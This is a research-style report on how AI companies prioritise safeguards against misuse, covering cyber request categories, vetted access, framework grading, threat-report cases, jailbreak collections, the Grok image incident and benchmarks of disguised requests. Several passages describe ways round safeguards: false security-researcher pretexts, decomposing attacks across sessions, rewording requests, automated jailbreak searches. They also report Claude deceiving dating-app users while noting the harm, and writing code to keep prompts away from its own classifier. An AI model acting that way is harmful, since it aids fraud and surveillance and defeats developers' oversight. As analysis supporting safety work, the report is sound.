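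OpenAI also applies more conservative safeguards to users it has flagged as higher risk, and has trained Astra to adjust its behaviour accordingly, according to its safety overview for the model. It has made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations as well. Both measures target people who keep trying to misuse the model, and the second should help against decomposition in particular. Neither fits neatly into a category defined by the wording of a single request.

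Some of the strongest safeguards protect against harms that have little to do with weapons. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities to models with weaker safeguards, but it also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's usefulness for building rival frontier models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the limits avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. The limits may improve safety, but they also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

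### Fable 5's categories of cyber request

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign, based mostly on whether attackers or defenders would gain more from an answer.

Anthropic's prohibited category covers activities that help attackers far more than defenders, are openly criminal or contribute to very great harm. Besides ransomware, they include sabotaging power stations or medical devices, attacking the shared systems that direct internet traffic, and writing, improving or debugging malicious software. Some of these activities have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise avoiding detection to test their alarms. Anthropic blocks such requests anyway because the possible harm is high and real attackers often do the same things.

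High-risk dual use covers much of security professionals' daily work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It also covers security assessments of industrial machinery, telephone networks and payment systems. Anthropic expects to block requests in this category until it has better ways of giving access only to people it knows to be trustworthy.

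Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems and testing encryption protocols for research. Benign use includes writing secure code, installing patches, analysing logs and asking about historical flaws. It also includes taking malicious software apart to see how it works, although repairing the same software would be prohibited. Both cases involve the same topic and differ only in how the answer is used.

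Anthropic classifies searches for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, by how hard the flaws are to find. It treats a search as low-risk if other models or tools can already find the flaws, and as high-risk if no other widely available model can. Allowing low-risk searches gives attackers little uplift because they can run the same searches elsewhere. Blocking these searches would mainly hurt defenders, whom Anthropic wants to be able to scan their own code.

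The boundary therefore depends on what competitors release. If another company publishes a model that finds harder flaws, Anthropic has a reason to let Fable find them too. This makes sense for one company acting alone, since it cannot prevent harm by refusing what everybody else provides. It is less reassuring for the industry, because each company could cite the others as a reason to relax its own limits.

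Fraud is outside these four categories. Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover scams or other deception that involves no malicious software, although separate classifiers block some out-of-scope subjects. Asking for an email that tricks someone into installing a virus is therefore a prohibited cyber request, while other safeguards handle requests for an email that tricks someone into sending money. The victim of the second email may well lose more, but the distinction is consistent with Anthropic giving its strictest cyber defences to harms that can spread from one machine to thousands.

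### The safety margin

Anthropic applies these categories with the safety margin described earlier, so it allows a request only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic says it expects to allow many low-risk requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, along with some benign ones.

In an invented example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for how dangerous they look, and harmful requests usually score above 70. Blocking only requests that score 70 or more would let through harmful ones that score 60, including some that a jailbreak has made look milder. Blocking at 40 catches most of those, but also stops an administrator whose harmless question scores 45. The margin between 40 and 70 protects against jailbreaks as well as plain requests, because a jailbreak has to lower the score much further to work.

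Anthropic added a new classifier when it brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in June 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is a considerable drawback because programmers are among the heaviest users of such models.

A block disrupts the user less than a flat refusal would, because another model takes over. At Fable 5's launch, requests that triggered the classifiers went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which told users about the switch and answered if it could. Anthropic says this affects less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A programmer with a harmless question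 therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, and an attacker gets little that the older model did not already offer. In the formula for the value of a fix, the fallback reduces the harm from over-refusal, which allows a wider margin.

Anthropic has since narrowed the range of requests it blocks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in these two areas, cyber accounted for roughly three quarters of them under Fable 5.1. Reducing mistakes in cybersecurity would then have helped far more users than the same improvement in biology.

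Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That is possible if the classifiers have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If Anthropic had only raised the blocking threshold, some harmful requests would presumably get through too. Either change would reduce the number of blocks, so the claim depends on Anthropic's own tests.

The margin also varies with the model. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the classifiers for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released in July 2026, trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because they allow analysis of source code, the form in which people write programs, but block searches for flaws in finished programs. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and the model was worse than Mythos 5 at combining many exploits into one attack. A weaker model helps attackers less, so blocking its answers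 prevents less harm for the same inconvenience.

Thezvi doubts that Anthropic applied this reasoning consistently. Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, yet it had lighter biology safeguards than Fable. He asks why Fable needed stricter safeguards if lighter ones were sufficient for Opus 5. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 has other weaknesses, such as wasting effort on checking its own work. He thinks this hardly justifies the difference, and later training might remove those weaknesses.

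### Access for vetted users

Restricted access lets a company set priorities by user as well as by subject. Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards allow it to offer the model to all users. Organisations that need more access can apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

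This arrangement makes broad blocking easier to justify, because Anthropic can block penetration testing for the public and move genuine testers to Mythos. The arrangement burdens legitimate users who work alone, fail the checks or do not apply.

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it limited the model to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. It had just expanded the programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry. He argued that defenders would match attackers' speed only when everyone could use such a model on their own systems. His objection has some force because most organisations that need defending are not in any such programme,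 but wider access to the least restricted model would also help attackers.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem by restricting the product instead of the customer. Claude Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs, even if Anthropic has not admitted them to its cyber programme. This lets them use the stronger model for defensive work without giving them an open chat window to ask it for anything else. The tool cannot prove that the customer owns the code, but it probably prevents many of the more dangerous uses.

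OpenAI similarly plans to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals, but only to a smaller group that it has approved separately under the name Daybreak Red. Approval applies to a particular field and use, so a company cleared for security work does not automatically get looser biology safeguards. Monitoring continues, and OpenAI still restricts the highest-risk help even for approved users, so in this respect its order of priorities still applies to them.

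### Grading the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. It gave each company a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

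Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Part of the gap between 54% and 100% may be unavoidable, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to learn from accidents.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on how they define risk tolerance, the greatest risk a company is willing to accept. They wanted companies to express it as a combination of probability and severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people. Every company scored below 25%. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining a measurable condition. The companies had thus singled out harms mainly by how bad they could be, and gave little indication of how likely they thought those harms were.

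A framework without probabilities is of limited use for deciding what to fix next. It may show that pathogens deserve more attention than fraud, but not whether halving the success of pathogen jailbreaks is worth more than blocking most plain fraud requests. Companies might reasonably reply that nobody knows these probabilities well, but even a rough range would let outsiders see which assumptions led to a decision and notice if a company later quietly accepted more risk.

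The newest system cards have a similar problem with thresholds. In one test of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the work of expert teams would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second biology threshold. Thezvi agrees with the conclusion but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher figure would have changed it.

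Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Companies tend to test for a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a new kind of misuse that is not on the list could go unnoticed until it appears in real conversations. This is a particular weakness of the two-track approach, because an unlisted harm will get only the general safeguards, however serious it is.

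Several companies also judge risk by comparison with their competitors, a practice that Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. Fable 5's rule on vulnerabilities shows that the practice has some justification, since the uplift from a model depends on what else is available. A company could reduce the danger by also setting an absolute limit on the help its model will give.

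The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Companies have also continued to revise the graded documents, including the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, so the individual scores reflect the documents as they stood in 2025. The finding about missing probabilities is more likely to still hold, because it applied to all 12 companies.

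### Legal requirements

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for much of what the frameworks lacked. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks (risks large enough to affect society as a whole) must give the EU's AI Office a framework.

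The Code requires these developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. For each, they must estimate the probability and severity of harm and say in advance what level of risk they would accept. Their safeguards must also hold up under deliberate attack, including jailbreaking, so testing only plain requests in these areas would not satisfy the Code.

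Signatories still have considerable freedom. The Code sets no fixed maximum for the success rate of jailbreaks and no order for addressing misuse routes. Everyday fraud is not among the four named risks, though a developer must also consider whether its model creates other systemic risks. The Code probably reinforces the two tracks, since its most demanding duties apply to a short list of catastrophes.

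California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Vague promises are also harder to break than precise ones, so a company worried about fines has some reason to write that it "may consider" a measure instead of promising to take it.

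### The gap between documents and decisions

Many decisions that set priorities never appear in a framework or system card. A published list of catastrophic harms does not show how many engineers work on pathogens and how many on fraud, or how long a known jailbreak went unfixed. Readers also would not normally learn about a proposed safeguard that managers rejected because it annoyed too many customers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say.

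Companies can also deploy a safeguard without telling the people it affects. When Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models, it did not at first notify users when the limits applied. Someone judging only by the model's behaviour might have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability. Anthropic described the practice in its 319-page *System Card* (2026), where outside readers noticed it. Two days after the launch, Anthropic noted in the card's change log that it had revised its description of these safeguards.

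People can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold even when the threshold is published. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for models that double the pace of its own AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated around the time of the Mythos 5.2 release that AI was speeding up this research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic stated in the system card that it did not believe the model had reached the threshold. Thezvi objected that Anthropic could not confidently deny that it had, given METR's estimate.

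The day after the release, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models, which its policy also counts, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements can both be true, but someone who read only the system card would have misunderstood where the company stood.

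## What recorded misuse of public models shows

Frameworks and system cards describe what companies prepare for. Once a model is public, a company can also see what people ask it for, and OpenAI found early on that this can be very different from what a company prepared for.

### The misuse OpenAI expected from GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It prepared mainly for influence operations, which are secret attempts to sway public opinion, and later for malicious software written with its coding model, Codex. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups who wanted to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives the examples of spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had either not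 foreseen such uses or not expected them to be so common.

The mistaken forecast also led OpenAI to limit the length of GPT-3's answers, because propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limits hardly affected how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts that draw attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

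This history shows more about the harms of misuse than about how users word harmful requests. GPT-3 had little training to refuse requests, so its users had little reason to disguise them. OpenAI said in 2022 that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents, but the large developers have since mostly published case studies.

### How companies find and choose their cases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish regular threat reports that describe people who misused their models and what the companies did to stop them. These reports are the best public evidence of how misusers ask for help, but they give very little basis for estimating how common each way of asking is.

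According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic finds cases through its detection tools, the staff who enforce its rules, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in it through tips, one from investigators who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. One of the biology cases began when a classifier blocked a request and staff investigated the sender.

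Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in its Gemini models and on the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, which sees some attacks from the victim's side. In one case, Google's analysts concluded from the style of a program that criminals had used AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. They didn't think the model was Gemini. Analysts can tell from such code that a model helped, but not how the criminals worded their requests.

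The contents page of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists eight entries, mostly scams and covert influence operations, including romance scams. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) also describes fake legal services and a harassment effort linked to a state. These cases are much closer to the everyday misuse of 2022 than to the catastrophes in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

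These cases do not show what percentage of misuse involves plain requests, false pretexts or jailbreaks. Anthropic does not tally its cases by how users asked, and it warns that they are the most notable and novel activity it found rather than typical misuse. A count of them would therefore mainly reflect what its investigators found interesting.

The largest published set of cases has a similar gap. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorted the activity by what the attackers wanted to do. Of the account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These numbers help a developer choose which harms to look at, but they do not show whether the 560 asked openly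 or gave a false reason for the request.

### Plain requests and ordinary-looking work

Users can still get help with some kinds of misuse through plain requests, without hiding very much. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Kenyan user asked for political posts in batches of exactly 50 and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public. A user in the Central African Republic told it to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into radio news. Others asked Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, and it helped them write briefings on dissidents.

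Blocking plain requests first probably makes the most sense for influence operations and surveillance, since so many of those requests evidently succeed. The harm from each success is harder to judge. Most of the influence operations Anthropic found had little or no real audience. A French advertising company used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. State media reached far more people because they already had radio and television channels.

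Many requests from attackers look like ordinary work. Google reports that attackers use language models most often for research and troubleshooting, which are also common legitimate uses. A developer cannot prevent this misuse with better refusals, because the harmful aim does not appear in the request.

The clearest example is a set of more than 20 dating apps from a Chinese studio, which Anthropic investigated in April 2026. Over two weeks, the studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 real people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users paid to keep talking and thought they were talking only to humans. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic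 sampled, including a few where its reasoning included a mention of the harm.

Work for weapons programmes can look equally mundane. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotations, while hiding the intended customers, who were probably military. Anthropic says such activity is especially hard to identify because each request seems unremarkable. This resembles decomposition, but the buyer may not have split up the work to deceive anyone, since purchasing already consists of small tasks.

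### What misusers do after a refusal

Anthropic's 2026 report gives a success rate for openly malicious requests in only one case, an Iranian operation. Claude refused nine of ten direct requests. It refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions. Ten requests from one operation are far too few to estimate a general refusal rate, but the sequence of events fits the argument that a refusal makes misuse about as hard as the next-easiest method.

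Several other users got around a refusal without any technical skill. Claude refused to help a Chinese user with a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but when the user asked again, it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. In Malaysia, the operator of an election-manipulation service negotiated milder wording whenever Claude objected. Two Iranian surveillance units found that Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but often helped them write profiling software.

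Some refusals did hold. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants, which the user wanted to do to provoke action against them. The user settled for stories from anonymous sources, which presumably put those people in less danger. A developer who counts only whether a user eventually got something harmful can easily overlook partial successes like this.

False pretexts appear repeatedly in Google's reports. In November 2025, Google described how people posed as security researchers or as students in a hacking competition to get answers that Gemini would otherwise have blocked. One user asked Gemini to identify weaknesses in a compromised system, was refused, and then got help by claiming to be in such a competition. Google found that the same person used this excuse for several weeks afterward, including for help with phishing (messages that trick people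 into giving up passwords or money). A false story can therefore be reused much like a jailbreak, at least by one person.

Google's staff call the use of invented expert roles a simple form of jailbreaking, though it is closer to a false pretext as defined earlier. The difference affects the fix, because a developer can train a model to resist strange text that no legitimate user needs, but training it to distrust anyone who claims to be a security expert would cause over-refusal.

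In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used Claude. Anthropic reported that the attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests, and that they divided the attack into tasks that seemed harmless without the surrounding context. They then ran Claude as an agent that carried out much of the work by itself. According to Guru and colleagues, the attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

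The campaign received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, yet the attackers used only 30 of the techniques in the standard catalogue of cyberattacks. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. The campaign differed from theirs in its software, which let Claude chain the steps together without waiting for instructions.

A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, hiding the software's purpose and dividing the work among sessions. Safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that no longer depended on Claude.

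### Moving to another model

The best-documented case of displacement is in biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had already set up a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

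Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then wrote a test that failed if one of these sensitive prompts reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the task as reducing over-refusal. By then, refusals barely hindered these users.

After a classifier on Anthropic's stronger models blocked a researcher's work on bird flu, the researcher moved to two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with analysis and planning. If that is right, the classifier achieved a good part of its purpose even though the researcher kept using Claude.

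The evidence on biology cannot show how often people seek weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm, and some of the work could lead to vaccines or painkillers. In the two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its best biological capabilities only to vetted users.

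Misusers may use several models even when none has refused their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI also found that misusers tended to add AI to their existing methods rather than build new ones around it. When misusers divide their work among several models, each company sees only some of the steps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives this as a reason for sharing findings across the industry.

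### How jailbreaks spread

Jailbreaks in the strict sense appear less often in these case studies than pretexts, reworded requests and requests that look like ordinary work. Two older collections of prompts show how people invented and copied jailbreaks when chatbots were new.

In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They classified 1,405 of them, or about 9%, as jailbreaks. They sorted similar jailbreaks into 131 groups, and found 28 user accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Some of the jailbreaks were therefore the work of a few persistent hobbyists, and anybody could copy their prompts.

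The five most effective prompts succeeded in about 95% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though those rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so a developer that searched the same public sites could have found and tested it. Blocking a well-known jailbreak like this was probably one of the easiest improvements available at the time.

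In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) looked for jailbreaks in two large collections of real chats instead of on forums. They extracted about 105,000 instances of jailbreak tactics and grouped them into roughly 5,700 kinds. Nobody had hired or instructed the users to break the models. The variety suggests that many people invent or adapt their own tactics, so blocking popular prompts word for word would miss many others. But each kind appeared about 18 times on average, so training against one kind might help with several prompts.

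Neither collection shows how much misuse involves jailbreaks. People share a prompt because it is clever or useful, and nobody needs to post a plain question on a forum. Many people also jailbreak chatbots for fun, so a prompt's popularity is weak evidence of how many people used it to cause harm.

By 2025, criminals could buy jailbreaks as part of a service. Google found that the underground market for AI tools had matured that year, with products for phishing, malicious software and finding security flaws. Google later identified a service called Xanthorox, whose sellers claimed to have their own model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers do not need to know what a jailbreak is. A single defence by the commercial developer might stop all of them, until the seller finds a way around it or switches to another developer's model.

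Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding ability who used AI to produce ransomware and then sold it to others. A user's skill can be a misleading guide to the harm they might cause, because a developer that ignored this user as an amateur would also have missed everyone who bought the software.

The most systematic search for a working attack in the 2026 records was aimed at Claude's hidden reasoning, not at help with weapons. An AI laboratory wanted that reasoning to train its own model. Anthropic says the laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and that Claude rejected the vast majority. The laboratory then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A low attack success rate gives much less protection than it appears to when an attacker can automate the search and reuse what works.

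### Grok's sexualised images

The largest recorded failure of this period did not require a jailbreak. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok edited many of the pictures, including some of children, and posted the results publicly.

Reuters counted 102 public attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis during ten minutes in early January, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. Complying with about one plain request in five was enough to cause harm on a large scale, because each request took only a few seconds and so many people made them.

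The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images from 4.6 million and scaled up the result. The sampling error for the 3 million estimate is only about 1% in either direction. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so it could easily be a fifth too high or too low.

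The estimate depends more on the definition of "sexualised" than on the sampling. The New York Times used a narrower definition and counted 1.8 million sexualised images of women among 4.4 million images over nine days, or 41%, compared with the campaign group's 65%. The group's estimate of 3 million also does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok made from a written description alone. It therefore doesn't measure how many times somebody's photograph was misused, though even a small fraction of 3 million would mean a very large number of victims.

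xAI began by limiting who could ask. On 9 January, it restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, although people could still use them for free in the separate Grok app. In terms of expected harm, this reduced the number of attempts but left the share that succeeded unchanged. It also meant that people could pay for a feature that victims wanted removed altogether.

On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block people from generating such images in places where they are illegal. This was the fix that addressed direct requests for these edits, and it came about two weeks after the problem became widely known. But when Reuters journalists tested Grok later that month with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still complied with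 most of their requests, even when they said the person in the picture had not agreed.

Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. The EU has since added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material to its AI rules. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

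These images would have ranked low in most companies' frameworks, and they are not among the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. Each image may seem a small harm compared with a pathogen, but a safeguard was also comparatively easy to add and would have hindered few legitimate users. Other companies' chatbots already refused such requests, and few people have a legitimate need to undress a stranger in a photograph. A developer that weighed the benefits of each safeguard against its drawbacks, instead of ranking harms by severity, would probably have put this one near the top.

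### Misuse that companies do not see

Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. For most misuse, only the developer has the conversations, and it can count only the misuse it detects. Openly harmful requests are the easiest to detect because their wording reveals the user's intent.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model for harmful help openly and another 1,000 disguise their requests. If the developer notices half of the open requests and one in 20 of the disguised ones, its records will contain 500 open requests and 50 disguised ones. It would conclude that 91% of misusers ask openly, when the true figure is 50%. If it then published its ten most interesting cases, most of them might be disguised, and readers would think that most misusers disguise their requests.

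Some users are hard to detect for reasons other than how they word their requests. The chikungunya platform sent its customers' requests through a service that kept no data, which hid their content from later review. A French-speaking activist ran a month of cyberattacks using only stolen API keys. These are the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so the activity looked as if it came from the keys' owners.

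Misuse can also appear to get worse because detection has improved. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of their year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed, although they also saw more attackers using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. The 832 accounts were selected because they had enough detail to classify the techniques used, so people who revealed little were less likely to be included. The score also partly measures how clear a user's intent is, so attackers who hide their intent can receive lower scores.

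Outside tips are a partial check on a developer's own detection, since they can identify people its systems had not flagged. A broader search can also help. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts in biology. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. This review is more informative than a list of striking cases because it includes harmless work, but it covers only users Anthropic could already link to those institutions.

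A developer could avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of conversations, not just those that looked suspicious. For common misuse such as fraud, this might give a fair estimate of how people ask for help. For rare misuse, it would be very expensive. If one conversation in a million involved a serious attempt to make a weapon, reviewers would have to read ten million to come across about ten, and they might not recognise those in which every question looked innocent.

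## What controlled tests show about plain and disguised requests

In a controlled test, researchers write the requests themselves, so they know which ones are harmful and can count every answer, including those a developer's monitoring would have missed. They can also make the same harmful request in plain and disguised forms and compare the answers. Such tests don't measure how often real users disguise their requests, but they can check some assumptions behind blocking plain harmful requests first, such as whether a model that refuses those also refuses disguised ones, and whether disguised requests get useful answers.

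### The effect of wording

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, ran its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark on 39 models. Every model did worse under attack than in its ordinary safety rating. MLCommons calls the difference the resilience gap. If jailbreaks had no effect, some models would have scored higher under attack by chance, so the effect is almost certainly real. But the count doesn't show how large the effect is, since a model that lost one point counts the same as a model that lost fifty.

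MLCommons' method for such tests, published in February 2026, covers only attacks that fit in a single message, so it leaves out decomposition and users who keep rewording a request over a long conversation. MLCommons also recommends checking, separately for each kind of attack, how accurately the automated judges score the answers, because a good average can hide a kind that they consistently misjudge.

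In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) of the data company Labelbox measured how much wording can affect refusals. They used AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers often use to test refusals. Many of the requests contain phrases that a careful criminal would not type, such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter had a language model rewrite the requests without these phrases while keeping the harmful aim and all the relevant details.

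Across ten models, the original AdvBench requests succeeded 3.86% of the time on average, and the rewritten ones 87.54%. On HarmBench, the average success rate was 10.55% for the original requests and 79.10% for the rewritten ones. Golchin and Wetter also tried StrongREJECT, a third set that they had not used to develop the method, and there rewriting raised the average from 3.54% to 88.06%. With several attempts at each request, the success rate was between 90% and 100% on every model. The ten models included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so these rates may not hold for models with the stronger safeguards of late 2026.

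If 100 people plainly ask a model for harmful help and the AdvBench figures apply, about four get an answer. If only five of the other 96, or about one in 20, reword their requests as well as Golchin and Wetter's program did, about four of them succeed too, so disguised requests cause as many successes as plain ones. A developer would then gain little by working on the 4% of plain requests that still succeed. However, most people would probably reword a request less skilfully than a program built for the purpose, and some would give up.

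The sets also contain fewer different requests than their size suggests. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to at least one other. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench is less repetitive, but under the looser definition 16% of its requests are duplicates, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems. A model that refuses one request in a group of near-copies will probably refuse the rest, so a high refusal rate may come from refusing much the same request many times.

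Golchin and Wetter conclude that AdvBench and HarmBench are unrealistic because even minimally capable attackers rarely use such blunt language. Records of real misuse only partly support this. The people who asked Grok to undress women in photographs said exactly what they wanted, and so did several of the propagandists whom Anthropic caught. The two test sets are useful for measuring whether a model refuses people who don't hide their aim, but they are a poor guide to what happens when somebody makes a small effort to hide it.

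### Rankings on plain and disguised requests

Plain requests might still show which models are safer than others, even if they make every model look safer than it is. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They asked seven models 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about harmful biology, first directly and then using four jailbreak methods and two versions of decomposition, with up to 12 calls to the model for each question. The table gives the share of questions for which they got the correct answer, using the most successful jailbreak and the more successful version of decomposition for each model.

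| Model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

The models come in nearly the same order in every column, so refusing direct questions predicted which models would resist attacks better, but it was a poor guide to how much they would reveal. Results range over 76 percentage points for direct questions but only 36 for decomposition, where even the most resistant model provided nearly half of the answers.

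The leading models now refuse nearly all plain requests about weapons, so a developer can't learn much from small differences in those refusal rates. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet look about equally safe when asked directly, yet jailbreaks obtained more than twice as many correct answers from Claude. A developer has to test disguised requests to find out how well its model resists misuse.

The study's design may also partly explain why the columns agree. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet had refused, so low scores for those two models on direct questions were almost guaranteed. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and all seven are now old.

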